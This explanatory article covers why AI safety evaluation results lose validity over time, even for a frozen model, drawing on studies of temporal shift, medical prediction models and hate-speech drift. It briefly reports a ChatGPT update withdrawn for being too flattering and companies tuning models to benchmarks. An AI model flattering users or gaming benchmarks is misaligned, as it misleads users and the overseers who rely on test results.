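# How safety evaluation results lose validity as the deployment world shifts

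## How can a safety result go out of date when the model has not changed?

A safety evaluation tests whether, and how often, an artificial intelligence model behaves harmfully. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the tester usually assembles a set of written requests (prompts), records the model's replies, and uses a rule to classify each reply as acceptable or unacceptable. Some evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a weapon. Others measure how often a model complies with requests it should refuse, or encourages someone in a crisis. Developers run most of these tests shortly before they release a model and publish the results in documents called system cards. Regulators have begun to use the results as their main empirical evidence for oversight, as Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*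 (2026).

A published failure rate reflects more than a model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. The rate can therefore go out of date even for a frozen model, one whose weights do not change after a given date and which people may use for months or years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) is mainly about future systems that keep learning from their users, and it treats the frozen model as the easy case: "The evaluation remains valid until the next discrete update". This is correct only as far as the weights are concerned. The same weights, given the same prompt under the same settings, produce the same spread of replies in December as in January.

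### What a failure rate describes

Kaur argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the elicitation (the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out what the model can do), the scoring rule, the threat model (who the attacker is assumed to be and what they can do), and how the testers sampled their prompts. Changing the sampling or the scoring rule changes the harm rate even when the model stays the same. A full statement of a result would be something like "in March 2026, for these 2,000 prompts, sent once each to the model without tools, 0.2% of replies met this definition of harmful", but people usually repeat only the "0.2%".

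*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point using driverless cars. If a company has tested its cars on certain roads, in certain weather and traffic, its result applies to those conditions, and it needs further evidence to make claims about others. The paper treats the tested conditions as part of the claim. A safety claim about a chatbot should include the test date for the same reason, because the people who use the chatbot in a given month, and what they want from it, are also conditions of the test.

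Reporting habits can make it easy to miss that a safety result has aged. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing models. It found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the share of replies that pass or fail, and that some benchmark authors present this share as the probability of unsafe behaviour. Yu and colleagues prefer the term "observed frequency". "Probability" sounds like a constant, which obscures the fact that the share was measured on a particular occasion.

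Sampling error is a separate weakness, which a larger test can reduce. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, in which the model produces no harmful replies. That result is strong evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 200 requests over 1 in 100, shifting the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. It is much weaker evidence for 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000, where the factor is only about 1.3. But even 50,000 prompts drawn from last year's requests would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate on last year's requests.

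### The frozen model and the deployed system

People use a language model as part of a larger deployed system. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a large language model system as one or more models together with prompts, safety policies, memory, tools, monitoring, human operators, and the retrieval components that fetch documents for the model to read. The operator can change most of this system at any time without changing the model's weights.

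An experiment in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) illustrates how much one setting can matter. Kaplan took Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, and further trained copies of it on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, even a copy trained on three-quarters harmful advice answered the test questions much like a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave worse answers as the share of harmful advice in their training rose. Operators do shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. Kaplan damaged the model on purpose and used only one small reasoning model, so the experiment shows that a setting can hide or expose a fault, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

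Commercial systems show gaps of this general kind. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a second model played a user sliding into conspiracy theories or delusions. They held half through the ordinary ChatGPT chat interface and half through the API, the programming interface that most researchers use for testing. OpenAI's documentation presents the models behind the two as matching. Yet through the API, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, while through the chat interface it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller and ran the other way. With 14 conversations per condition, the exact ratios are not very reliable, and the researchers had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the underlying models were the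 same. Still, a tester who used only the API would have published results that did not match the product most people used.

Developers sometimes replace a model but keep its name, and the resulting change in behavior is easily confused with a safety result ageing. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave an early demonstration. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions, and the June version answered 5%. Because these were two versions of the model, the drop is not evidence about how results age when the model's weights stay the same.

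The same caution applies to a more dramatic finding by Kirgis and colleagues. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. The API name stayed the same, but OpenAI can point it at a new version at any time. Two runs of an unchanged model may also disagree, because models answer differently each time. Kaplan therefore starts by comparing a model with itself, to learn how large a difference chance alone produces.

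### Three kinds of shift

Even if the weights and everything around them stay the same, the requests a model receives can still change as the world does. A system's deployment distribution is the mix of inputs it receives in real use during a given period, and a temporal shift is any change over time between the conditions of the test and the conditions of use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) name several causes: new applications, world events, new third-party tools, seasonal patterns of use, and privacy changes that alter which conversations a developer may sample. They conclude that any forecast of how often a model will misbehave is conditional on the traffic used to make it.

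Statisticians write x for an input, y for the right answer or label, and P(x, y) for how often each pair occurs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the general problem for prediction systems as a difference between this distribution in training and in deployment. For an evaluation, the comparison runs between the test and later use. Since

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x),$$

a difference can enter through the inputs, through the answer that is right for a given input, or through both.

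In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while the right answer to each input stays the same. Suppose evaluators test a chatbot on short, single questions about medicines. A year later, many users paste in long medical records and ask their question at the end of a forty-message conversation. The right answers haven't changed, but if the model makes mistakes more often in long conversations, its failure rate rises.

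In base-rate shift, the share of harmful (or otherwise positive) cases changes. This matters most for detectors, the filters that flag dangerous messages. For example, suppose a detector misses 10% of harmful messages (its false negative rate) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). If 100 out of 100,000 messages are harmful, the detector catches 90, misses 10, and also flags 999 harmless messages, so about one flag in twelve is correct. Then a wave of fraud raises the number of harmful messages to 1,000 out of 100,000. Both error rates still match the test results, but the detector now misses 100 harmful messages, and nearly half of its flags are correct. An ambiguous message is also more likely to be harmful than before. Base-rate shift overlaps with covariate shift because it also changes the mix of inputs. It has its own name because harmful messages as a group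 look the same as before, as do harmless ones, and only their proportions have changed.

Concept drift occurs when the right answer to the same input changes. For example, a test might count a reply to a suicidal user as safe if it gives the number of a particular helpline. If that helpline closes, the same reply to the same message becomes a failure. Many authors call any shift over time "concept drift", and some then divide it into "real" drift, where the right answer changes, and "virtual" drift, where only the inputs change. The narrow sense is more useful for safety testing because it identifies cases where the test's answer key is no longer correct.

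None of these shifts is necessarily harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that a difference between distributions does not by itself establish failure, because the effect depends on which features changed and whether safe behaviour relies on them. If a chatbot's users switch from asking about recipes to asking about gardening, that is a covariate shift, but few safety teams need to worry about it.

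### The result, the questions and the scoring

People who call an evaluation outdated may mean that its result, its questions or its scoring is out of date, and each problem needs a different fix.

A safety result goes out of date when the published number no longer describes how the model is currently used. Rerunning the test does not reveal this, because the same prompts and weights give the same number, apart from noise. Williams and colleagues examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models and measured how often various kinds of misbehaviour occurred each week. For the median kind, the rate varied more during a single model's service life than it changed from one model to the next, while for the most variable kinds the change of model made the larger difference. The median result is some evidence that changing traffic can outweigh a change of model, but OpenAI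 also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) during the same periods, and the researchers could not separate its effect from that of traffic.

Test questions go out of date when they no longer resemble what people ask, and rerunning them then shows how the model handles past use rather than current use. Williams and colleagues also tried forecasting the behaviour of new models from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. Age is only part of the difference, since the WildChat users had come for free access to older models and had agreed to have their conversations published.

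The scoring goes out of date when the standard for a good reply changes, or when the grader does. Many evaluations use another AI model as the grader, and developers revise its instructions. OpenAI's researchers had to recompute GPT-5's rates to compare it with its successors, because the graders had changed since the company published GPT-5's system card. The definition of a failure can matter as much as the grader. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, answered 6.1% of the test's prompts with gibberish, while Google's Gemma produced almost no gibberish but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. If a tester started counting gibberish as a failure, GPT-OSS's failure rate would rise by about six percentage points and Gemma's would barely change.

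*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recorded each benchmark result with its dataset version and test conditions where the original papers reported them. Without that record, a later reader who finds a different number cannot tell whether the difference comes from the model, the questions or the grader.

### How a change of traffic changes the failure rate

The effect of a changing mix is simple arithmetic. Divide the requests into groups. If w is a group's share of traffic at time t, and f is the model's failure rate within that group, then

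$$\text{overall failure rate}(t) = \sum_{g} w_g(t) \times f_g .$$

The weights of a frozen model help to fix the values of f. They have no influence on w.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. At the time of the test, 95% of requests are ordinary, 4% are sensitive (such as questions about drugs or self-harm) and 1% are adversarial, meaning that the user is trying to make the model misbehave. The model fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests, 1% of sensitive ones and 10% of adversarial ones, so its overall failure rate is 0.235%. Later the mix changes to 90% ordinary, 6% sensitive and 4% adversarial, and the overall rate rises to 0.55%. Attackers then find better tactics, which raise the failure rate on adversarial requests to 30% and the overall rate to 1.35%.

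| Requests | At the test | New mix | New mix and new tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% × 0.1% = 0.095% | 90% × 0.1% = 0.090% | 90% × 0.1% = 0.090% |
| Sensitive | 4% × 1% = 0.040% | 6% × 1% = 0.060% | 6% × 1% = 0.060% |
| Adversarial | 1% × 10% = 0.100% | 4% × 10% = 0.400% | 4% × 30% = 1.200% |
| Overall | 0.235% | 0.550% | 1.350% |

For a million requests, these rates give 2,350 expected failures at first, then 5,500, then 13,500. At the end, nine in ten requests are still ordinary, and the model handles them as well as it did before. Nearly all of the increase comes from a group that made up one in a hundred requests during testing.

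Yu and colleagues propose a calculation for single categories of harm, which multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by the prevalence of such requests in real conversations. In a benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of requests for hateful content. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations, self-harm requests made up about 5 in 10,000 conversations and hateful ones about 14 in 10,000. Multiplying gives roughly 1 unrefused request in 90,000 conversations for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hate, a sixfold difference despite similar refusal rates. Yu and colleagues stress that failing to refuse is only a proxy for harm. The prevalence figures also date from when WildChat was collected. If the share of self-harm requests has doubled since then, the estimate for self-harm doubles too, even though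 the model responds as it did before.

In the invented example, the old test data are enough to predict the rise from 0.235% to 0.55%. The testers recorded a failure rate for each group, so anyone who learns the groups' new shares can put them into the formula, a procedure known as reweighting. The further rise to 1.35% cannot be predicted this way, because it depends on the 30% figure, which is not in the test data.

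Whether testers could have predicted the rise depends partly on how they grouped the attempts. For example, the original 10% might have been an average over two known tactics, a crude one that worked 2% of the time and made up five-sixths of the attempts, and a clever one that worked 50% of the time and made up the rest. If attackers then shift to the clever tactic until it makes up seven attempts in twelve, the average rises to 30%. Testers who had kept separate records for the two tactics could have calculated that in advance. But if the rise comes from a tactic that nobody had thought of at the time of the test, the testers have no record to reweight, and they can't assume that the tactic's failure rate is low.

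### Temporal validity

Social scientists faced this problem before AI evaluators did. They use the term external validity for whether a finding holds outside the setting that produced it. The political scientist Kevin Munger gave the name temporal validity to cases where the other setting is in the future. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) points out that it always is. Knowledge decay is the loss of a finding's usefulness as the world changes. Munger was mainly concerned with research on online behaviour, where the platforms and habits under study can change before other researchers have had time to build on the results.

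Munger starts from a standard method that economists developed for applying the results of job-training programmes in one place to another. Researchers estimate a programme's effect for each type of person in the first place, then average those effects over the mix of people in the second. This is the same operation as reweighting a failure rate. It works only if every type of person in the second place also appears, with some minimum frequency, in the first, which is called the support condition. Munger argues that this condition may well hold between two towns but eventually fails between past and future, because the future contains cases that no past study could have included.

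One of his examples concerns family size. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third. Researchers with census data on 12 million people, from many countries and years, could predict the size of this effect quite well for a new country and year. But the effect would be zero in a country that had begun to enforce a strict two-child limit, and more data from countries without the limit would not help predict that. Another example is censorship before the Arab Spring, when studies of how governments controlled the news dated from before protesters carried camera phones. Similarly, an old safety test predates a new jailbreak, which is an input written to make a model give help that its safety training should refuse.

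Munger concedes that the strongest form of the claim, that a big enough shock wipes out all earlier knowledge, is extreme. Some of what researchers know carries over, and they have to judge which old cases a new one resembles. Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) raise a further objection in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*. They summarise a later article by Munger as a contradiction: external validity requires knowledge of the target, the target lies in the future, and nobody has knowledge of the future. They answer that much social change comes from people adapting to incentives, which researchers can study. One of their examples is AI, where companies have a strong reason to tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so we should expect those benchmarks to become worse measures of ability.

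Attackers tend to drop tactics that fail and copy those that work. An evaluator can therefore predict with some confidence that a model's failure rate on adversarial requests will rise if the model and its defences stay the same. But the evaluator can't work out the size of the rise from attackers' incentives, and a decision to keep the model in service may depend on whether the new failure rate is 12% or 30%.

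Later work tries to make the idea measurable. *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization* uses a measure of the distance between two distributions to derive limits on how fast the uncertainty of an old estimate grows, under stricter or looser assumptions. Rubin reports in *Contained Experiments, Reproducibility Crisis?, Six Types of Metascience, and Personal Predictions* that Munger has since proposed comparing the speed of experimentation with the speed at which its subject changes. By that comparison, an evaluation that takes six weeks may work well for a kind of request that changes over years, but be out of date by the time it is published for one that changes every month.

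## What happens when a frozen model meets later data and different users?

Researchers who build prediction models usually shuffle their data and set some of it aside for testing. If the data covers 2015 to 2020, this random split puts examples from every year in both the training set and the test set. A deployed model, however, receives inputs that date from after its training. Researchers can imitate this with a chronological split, in which they train the model on data from before a chosen date, freeze the model, and test it on data from after that date.

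How the data is split between training and testing can change the result a great deal. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict how strongly candidate drugs bind to proteins. Its predictions for 2017 to 2020 had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured values when the training data included examples from those years as well as earlier ones, but only 0.36 when the training data stopped at 2016.

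Studies of this kind mostly measure accuracy rather than safety, and many use models far smaller than a current chatbot, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly a refusal rate goes out of date. They do show how much a score can change without any change to the weights, and for which kinds of task.

### Harder data or an older model?

A frozen model may score lower on later data because the model is out of date or because the later data are harder for any model. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, separated these causes by keeping the test set fixed and changing the year of the training data. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on eight tasks. One task was to tell from a single tweet whether its author, a US politician, was a Republican or a Democrat. They measured performance with F1, which combines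 precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds) and runs here from 0 to 100.

A copy of GPT-2 trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on other tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on tweets from 2020. But a copy trained on 2020 tweets scored only 78.0 on 2020 tweets, so that year was harder even for an up-to-date model. If S(a, b) is the score of a model trained on year a and tested on year b, the fall divides into two parts:

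$$\underbrace{S(2015,2015)-S(2015,2020)}_{43.0}=\underbrace{S(2015,2015)-S(2020,2020)}_{13.4\ \text{(harder year)}}+\underbrace{S(2020,2020)-S(2015,2020)}_{29.6\ \text{(older model)}}$$

Someone who relies on the published 91.4 is wrong by the full 43 points, whatever the cause. For deciding whether to retrain, the relevant figure is 29.6, because retraining would not recover the rest.

Part of the fall probably comes from a base-rate shift. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. Unfamiliar language seems to explain less. When Luu and colleagues gave the 2015 model extra training on unlabelled tweets from 2020, its score on 2020 tweets rose only from 48.4 to 50.8, and a larger improvement required new labelled examples.

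Performance on other tasks hardly declined. Scores for predicting the star rating of a Yelp restaurant review fell by about one point over five years. On a second Twitter task, classifying names as people, organisations or places, scores fell by about one point for each period between training and test, compared with nearly eight for political affiliation. The rate of decline therefore depends on the task as well as the source of the text.

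Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2021) applied the same kind of control to next-word prediction. They trained one language model on text up to September 2017 and another on an equal amount of text that included material from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on the same 24,000 documents from those two years and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The older model's perplexity was 6% higher on one collection of news, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap widened month by month, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics.

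The effect on some words is much larger than these averages. For 287 words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok", the older model's perplexity was about 110, compared with 22 for all words. It was about 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document. It dropped to 76 the second time if the first appearance was still in the model's context, because the model could copy the word. This is one reason a deployed system with web search may age differently from its weights alone. A smaller model with recent training data could also outperform one 60% larger without it.

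### How typical are the large drops?

*Wild-Time* became a standard reference for how model performance declines over time. Yao and colleagues assembled five datasets and six tasks, trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for predictions of hospital deaths, which are scored by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 50%.

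| Task | Unused data from the training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student in a yearbook photo | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a scientific paper | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, and other authors repeat similar figures. But the scores in the table fall by 11.5 points on average, or about 15% of their starting values. Yao and colleagues tried 13 training methods, including several designed for changing data, and none consistently closed the gap.

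These tasks are not a fair sample of what happens to models over time, because Yao and colleagues only included datasets that showed "substantial performance degradation" and a gradual decline. They left out a rainfall dataset because a model trained only on earlier months did almost as well on later ones (46.1% correct) as a model whose training data included those later months (47.6%). They also left out the drug-binding data, where the drop was large but too sudden. *Wild-Time* is good evidence that large drops occur in real data, but it doesn't show much about how common they are.

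Performance does not always fall steadily as data gets further in time from the training data. The yearbook models, trained on photos from before 1970, did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. Fashions can come back, so an older test result may sometimes fit the present better than a more recent one.

### Current language models on dated questions

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) sorted benchmark questions by date and gave them to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. When predicting which papers a scientific article cites, both versions did worse on more recent articles, but when answering questions about news stories, they did better on more recent ones. A single score for all years would have hidden both trends.

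The researchers then ran 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, including medical questions, patents and software vulnerabilities. They used each model's score in one year to predict its score in a later year. The predictions became less accurate as the gap grew from one year to eight, and large errors grew most. On a benchmark of programming problems, predictions from twelve-month-old scores had more than twice the error of predictions from one-month-old scores. For year-by-year predictions, using only the latest score reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. Most published benchmark scores are averages of that kind.

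The experiment shows that a frozen model's score depends on the period its questions come from. It does not test GPT-5.6 on the future, because the news questions end in 2020, long before the model existed. To measure the effect of later text, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each year of several web collections and tested it on the other years. The models' predictions got worse as the gap between the training and test years grew, and the decline was greater for text written after the training year than for text written before it.

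In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to observe models becoming outdated after release. Their benchmark, FreshBench, uses multiple-choice forecasting questions, such as which range President Biden's approval rating would fall into on a given day. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 66% of questions from before its release, and 45%, 39%, 36%, 47% and 43% of those from successive two-month periods afterwards.

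Zhu and colleagues describe such falls as "temporal degeneration", but this one looks more like a single step than a gradual decline, because the model lost about 20 points at once and then moved up and down. A likely explanation is that its training data already contained the outcomes of many older questions. If so, the 66% partly measured recall. For a safety evaluator, this is a different problem from ageing, because the original result would have overstated the model's forecasting ability even on the day of publication.

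The researchers also measured how well open models predicted new text. Performance was stable on new Wikipedia articles but worsened on new BBC reports. Another model, asked to sort about 500 passages from each source, classed 98% of the Wikipedia passages as historical and 92% of the BBC passages as recent. An article written this morning about the history of India contains little that is new to a model, so a test item's date can be a poor guide to how new its content is.

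#### Do the best models age fastest?

Studies disagree about whether the model that scores best at first stays the best choice. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compared many network designs on yearbook photos, product reviews and scientific abstracts. The designs that picked out small, informative details were the most accurate in the training period, but their accuracy fell fastest because those details changed most. Networks that relied on coarser features from earlier general training started out less accurate and declined more slowly. By contrast, *Building for Tomorrow* (Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga, 2022) found that the text classifier with the best initial score usually stayed the best, because the others lost about as much.

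The two findings are compatible if the leading model starts far enough ahead. On FreshBench, GPT-4 had fallen to 43% by July and August 2024, while a 2023 version of the weaker GPT-3.5 had fallen to 26%. An old comparison may therefore still identify the better model after both scores have become inaccurate.

### Loans and mines

Few studies follow one unchanged model for years. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, simulated this with records of 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 to predict which borrowers would default, then applied it unchanged to each year's loans from 2010 through 2018. Its AUC averaged 0.608 over those nine years, compared with 0.661 for a model retrained every year on the previous three years of loans and 0.641 for one retrained only once, with two smaller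 adjustments.

Time may not explain the whole difference. The static model was trained on data from June 2007 to December 2009, almost entirely during a financial crisis. A model trained on two and a half ordinary years of data might have degraded less. A bank would have faced the same problem, though, because it could not have known in 2010 how unusual its recent borrowers would turn out to be.

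Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained small networks to locate a person walking through a historic German silver mine, using magnetic readings from the smartphone in the person's hand. They later returned to the mine to test the same networks. Each network had to choose among 95 combinations of place and walking direction. The score was precision averaged over these 95 classes, where precision is the share of a network's predictions of a given class that were correct.

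The median precision of 112 network configurations was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 with a phone that had supplied no training data, and 0.532 when the person carrying the phone was also new. Within each configuration, the random split overstated performance by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person. The models' age did not contribute to the 0.41 gap, because all the recordings came from the same campaign.

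Much of the excess came from near-duplicate examples. Each example was a stretch of up to 700 consecutive readings, about 14 seconds of walking, and the next example could begin just one reading later. Two such examples share 99.86% of their content. A random shuffle can put one in the training set and the other in the test set, which inflates the model's score because it has already trained on nearly identical data. Chatbot evaluations could have the same problem if testers split one user's messages between the two sets.

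After 34 months, the researchers returned with a newer phone and the person whose recordings they had kept out of training. With the best input features, the unchanged models' median precision fell from 0.656 in the earlier test with a new person to 0.422 on the 42 classes that people could still reach. Guessing would have scored 0.024. Some of the drop came from the location labels. The mine's physical markers were gone, so the team reconstructed their positions from plans, and a prediction near a boundary could count as wrong even though the magnetic signal was the same. Platte and colleagues conclude that changes in the signal itself account for at most 23 percentage points of the drop.

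A tester who had reused the original list of 95 classes would have reported a precision of 0.187, a fall of 47 percentage points. Half of that fall would have come from corridors that people could no longer enter.

### New patients and new hospitals

A safety result can stop holding when the users change, even if no time has passed. Thomas and colleagues describe a similar problem in an early handwriting recognition competition, for which the US standards agency NIST supplied training samples written by Census workers and official test samples written by high-school students. Systems with an error rate below 1% on the workers' writing did much worse on the students'. Researchers later mixed samples from the two groups to make MNIST, which became one of the most popular datasets in machine learning. Mixing them made the contest fairer, but the test no longer showed how a system performs when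 new people start to use it.

Medicine has some of the best measurements of this problem, because hospitals eventually learn which patients fell ill. Epic supplies hospitals with patient-record software that includes a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as having "static coefficients", so every hospital used the same fixed formula. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that this version's AUC in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic's prediction tools as a group performed worse, and less consistently, in hospitals than in the company's own figures.

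Different patients explain only part of that range, because the outside studies also defined sepsis and scored predictions differently. For example, a study may score every prediction separately or only the highest risk the model gave each patient during a stay. Epic's second version, released in November 2022, trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for it across four US health systems and 227,091 hospital stays. These results suggest an improvement, though the study still found many false alarms and the four systems were no longer running one frozen model.

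A smaller study shows that a model can still rank patients well after its risk estimates have become inaccurate. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model built with data from 928 surgical patients and then applied, unchanged, to 152 later ones. Its AUC, which measures ranking, was 0.88 in the later group, but its risk estimates were now too high on average and too extreme. The calibration slope was 0.58, and a slope below 1 means that the estimates are spread too widely.

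The later patients did not differ significantly from the earlier ones in any of the model's six input characteristics, or in the share who became very thirsty (51% against 55%). With only 152 patients, the study could have missed modest differences, but a hospital that checked only whether its patients looked the same would have had no warning. The model still works for a nurse deciding whom to visit first, but it does not work as tested for a rule such as "treat everyone whose risk is above 50%". Some readers of a published safety result likewise want to know which of two models is safer, while others want to know how many failures to expect.

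Results from longer-running services are similarly mixed. In *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy*, one model's ability to identify patients who would complete an online therapy course stayed fairly stable in later years, while another's ability to identify early dropouts weakened. *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information in Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* applied unadjusted models to later referrals, which came from a different mix of hospital departments. The paper cautions against attributing the result to the models' ageing alone, because the service had also changed.

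### New users of chatbots

A general chatbot doesn't screen its users the way a hospital admits patients, so its users can change faster. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans that were unrelated to work rose from 53% in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later. People under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults, and use grew especially fast in low- and middle-income countries. Growth in those countries brings more conversations in languages that a mainly English test leaves out, and safety scores can differ between languages.

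OpenAI's statements from 2025 show that its tests had lagged behind some of these uses. In May, it explained why it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too flattering. People were seeking deeply personal advice from the chatbot much more than a year earlier, it wrote, and this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. In August, it acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. In October, it added emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm, to the standard safety tests for future models. Good results on the earlier standard tests were therefore weak evidence that the chatbot was safe for a lonely user who talked to it every night.

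These documents record a change in how models were used and tested. They don't measure how much the failure rate of any one frozen model rose as a result. That would require testing the same weights, with the same surrounding software, on comparable samples of conversations from both periods.

The people in a test matter even more when the result is about what they can do with a model's help. Evaluators use "uplift" to mean the difference in success between people who have the model and similar people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

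This result applies to novices, so it doesn't establish that mid-2025 models give no uplift in biology. A novice may fail because of clumsy handling of equipment, which written advice does little to fix. A trained biologist already has those skills and might lack knowledge that a model can supply, or might need no help at all. We can't tell which from a trial of novices. Novices also change over time. People who have used chatbots every day for two more years may ask better questions and notice more wrong answers, in which case the same weights could help them more than they helped the trial's participants.

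### Where performance held up

Some frozen models and old tests have lasted well. Alkhalifa and colleagues tested text classifiers on datasets spanning 6 to 19 years and found that performance declined less on book reviews than on social media posts. Yelp reviews were the most stable of the tasks Luu and colleagues tried, and their vocabulary also changed least. The words people use to praise a meal meant much the same in 2019 as in 2013, while those that mark a tweet as Republican depend on who is in office and what the parties are arguing about at the time.

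Technical benchmarks can also stay usable because the information they depend on moves to another source. *Still Fresh?* (2026) examined a search benchmark built from questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, whose code changes constantly. In a collection of documents from October 2025, 202 of the 203 questions still had supporting documents, and the ranking of search systems was nearly unchanged. Code that developers had removed from one project had often moved to a related or competing one, and the benchmark covered several projects. A benchmark limited to one of those projects might have become outdated much faster.

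The sepsis model in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* kept a high score by giving no prediction when a case looked too unlike its training data. Its developers trained it on patients admitted up to March 2019 and tested it on patients admitted to the same hospital between August 2019 and February 2020. Its AUC was 0.94 in the emergency department and 0.95 in intensive care. The model withheld predictions for 14% to 25% of the time periods examined, depending on the patient group. In intensive care, it did so about twice as often when the patient had sepsis, although very few septic patients went without any prediction at all. The test covered less than a year and ended just before COVID-19 brought a new kind of patient into hospitals in large numbers.

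Abstaining works only if unfamiliar cases look unfamiliar. The same condition limits a method proposed by Alkhalifa and colleagues, which uses the overlap in vocabulary between old and new text to estimate how well a classifier will last. The method needs no new labelled data, and it would have correctly marked restaurant reviews as safer than tweets. But it would miss a case like the thirst model, where the risk estimates were wrong even though the patients looked much the same as before.

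## How does language change affect tests of hate speech detection?

Online platforms use hate speech detectors to choose which posts to remove or send to a human moderator, and language model developers often include hate speech benchmarks in their safety tests. Both the detectors and the benchmarks rely on example sentences that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. The labels reflect what the words meant to those people at the time, and insults can change meaning within a few months.

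In Britain, gammon is cured pork, but from 2017 people also used the word as an insult for older white men with reactionary views, especially Brexit supporters, comparing their flushed faces to the meat. As Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hatevolution*, the word changed in meaning, topic (from food to politics) and tone at the same time. "Look at that gammon" was probably about dinner in 2015, but by 2018 it could easily be an insult. If a test still labels such a sentence harmless, it marks a detector wrong for correctly flagging the insult. This is concept drift, where the right answer to the same input changes. The older meaning also survives, so a filter that blocked the word would also remove harmless text such as recipes.

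Slurs can gain a friendly meaning when the people they target reclaim them, as many gay and transgender people have done with "queer". A detector that still treats every use as hostile will then remove posts by the people it is supposed to protect. Relabelling the test sentences does not fully solve this, because the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and hostile from another.

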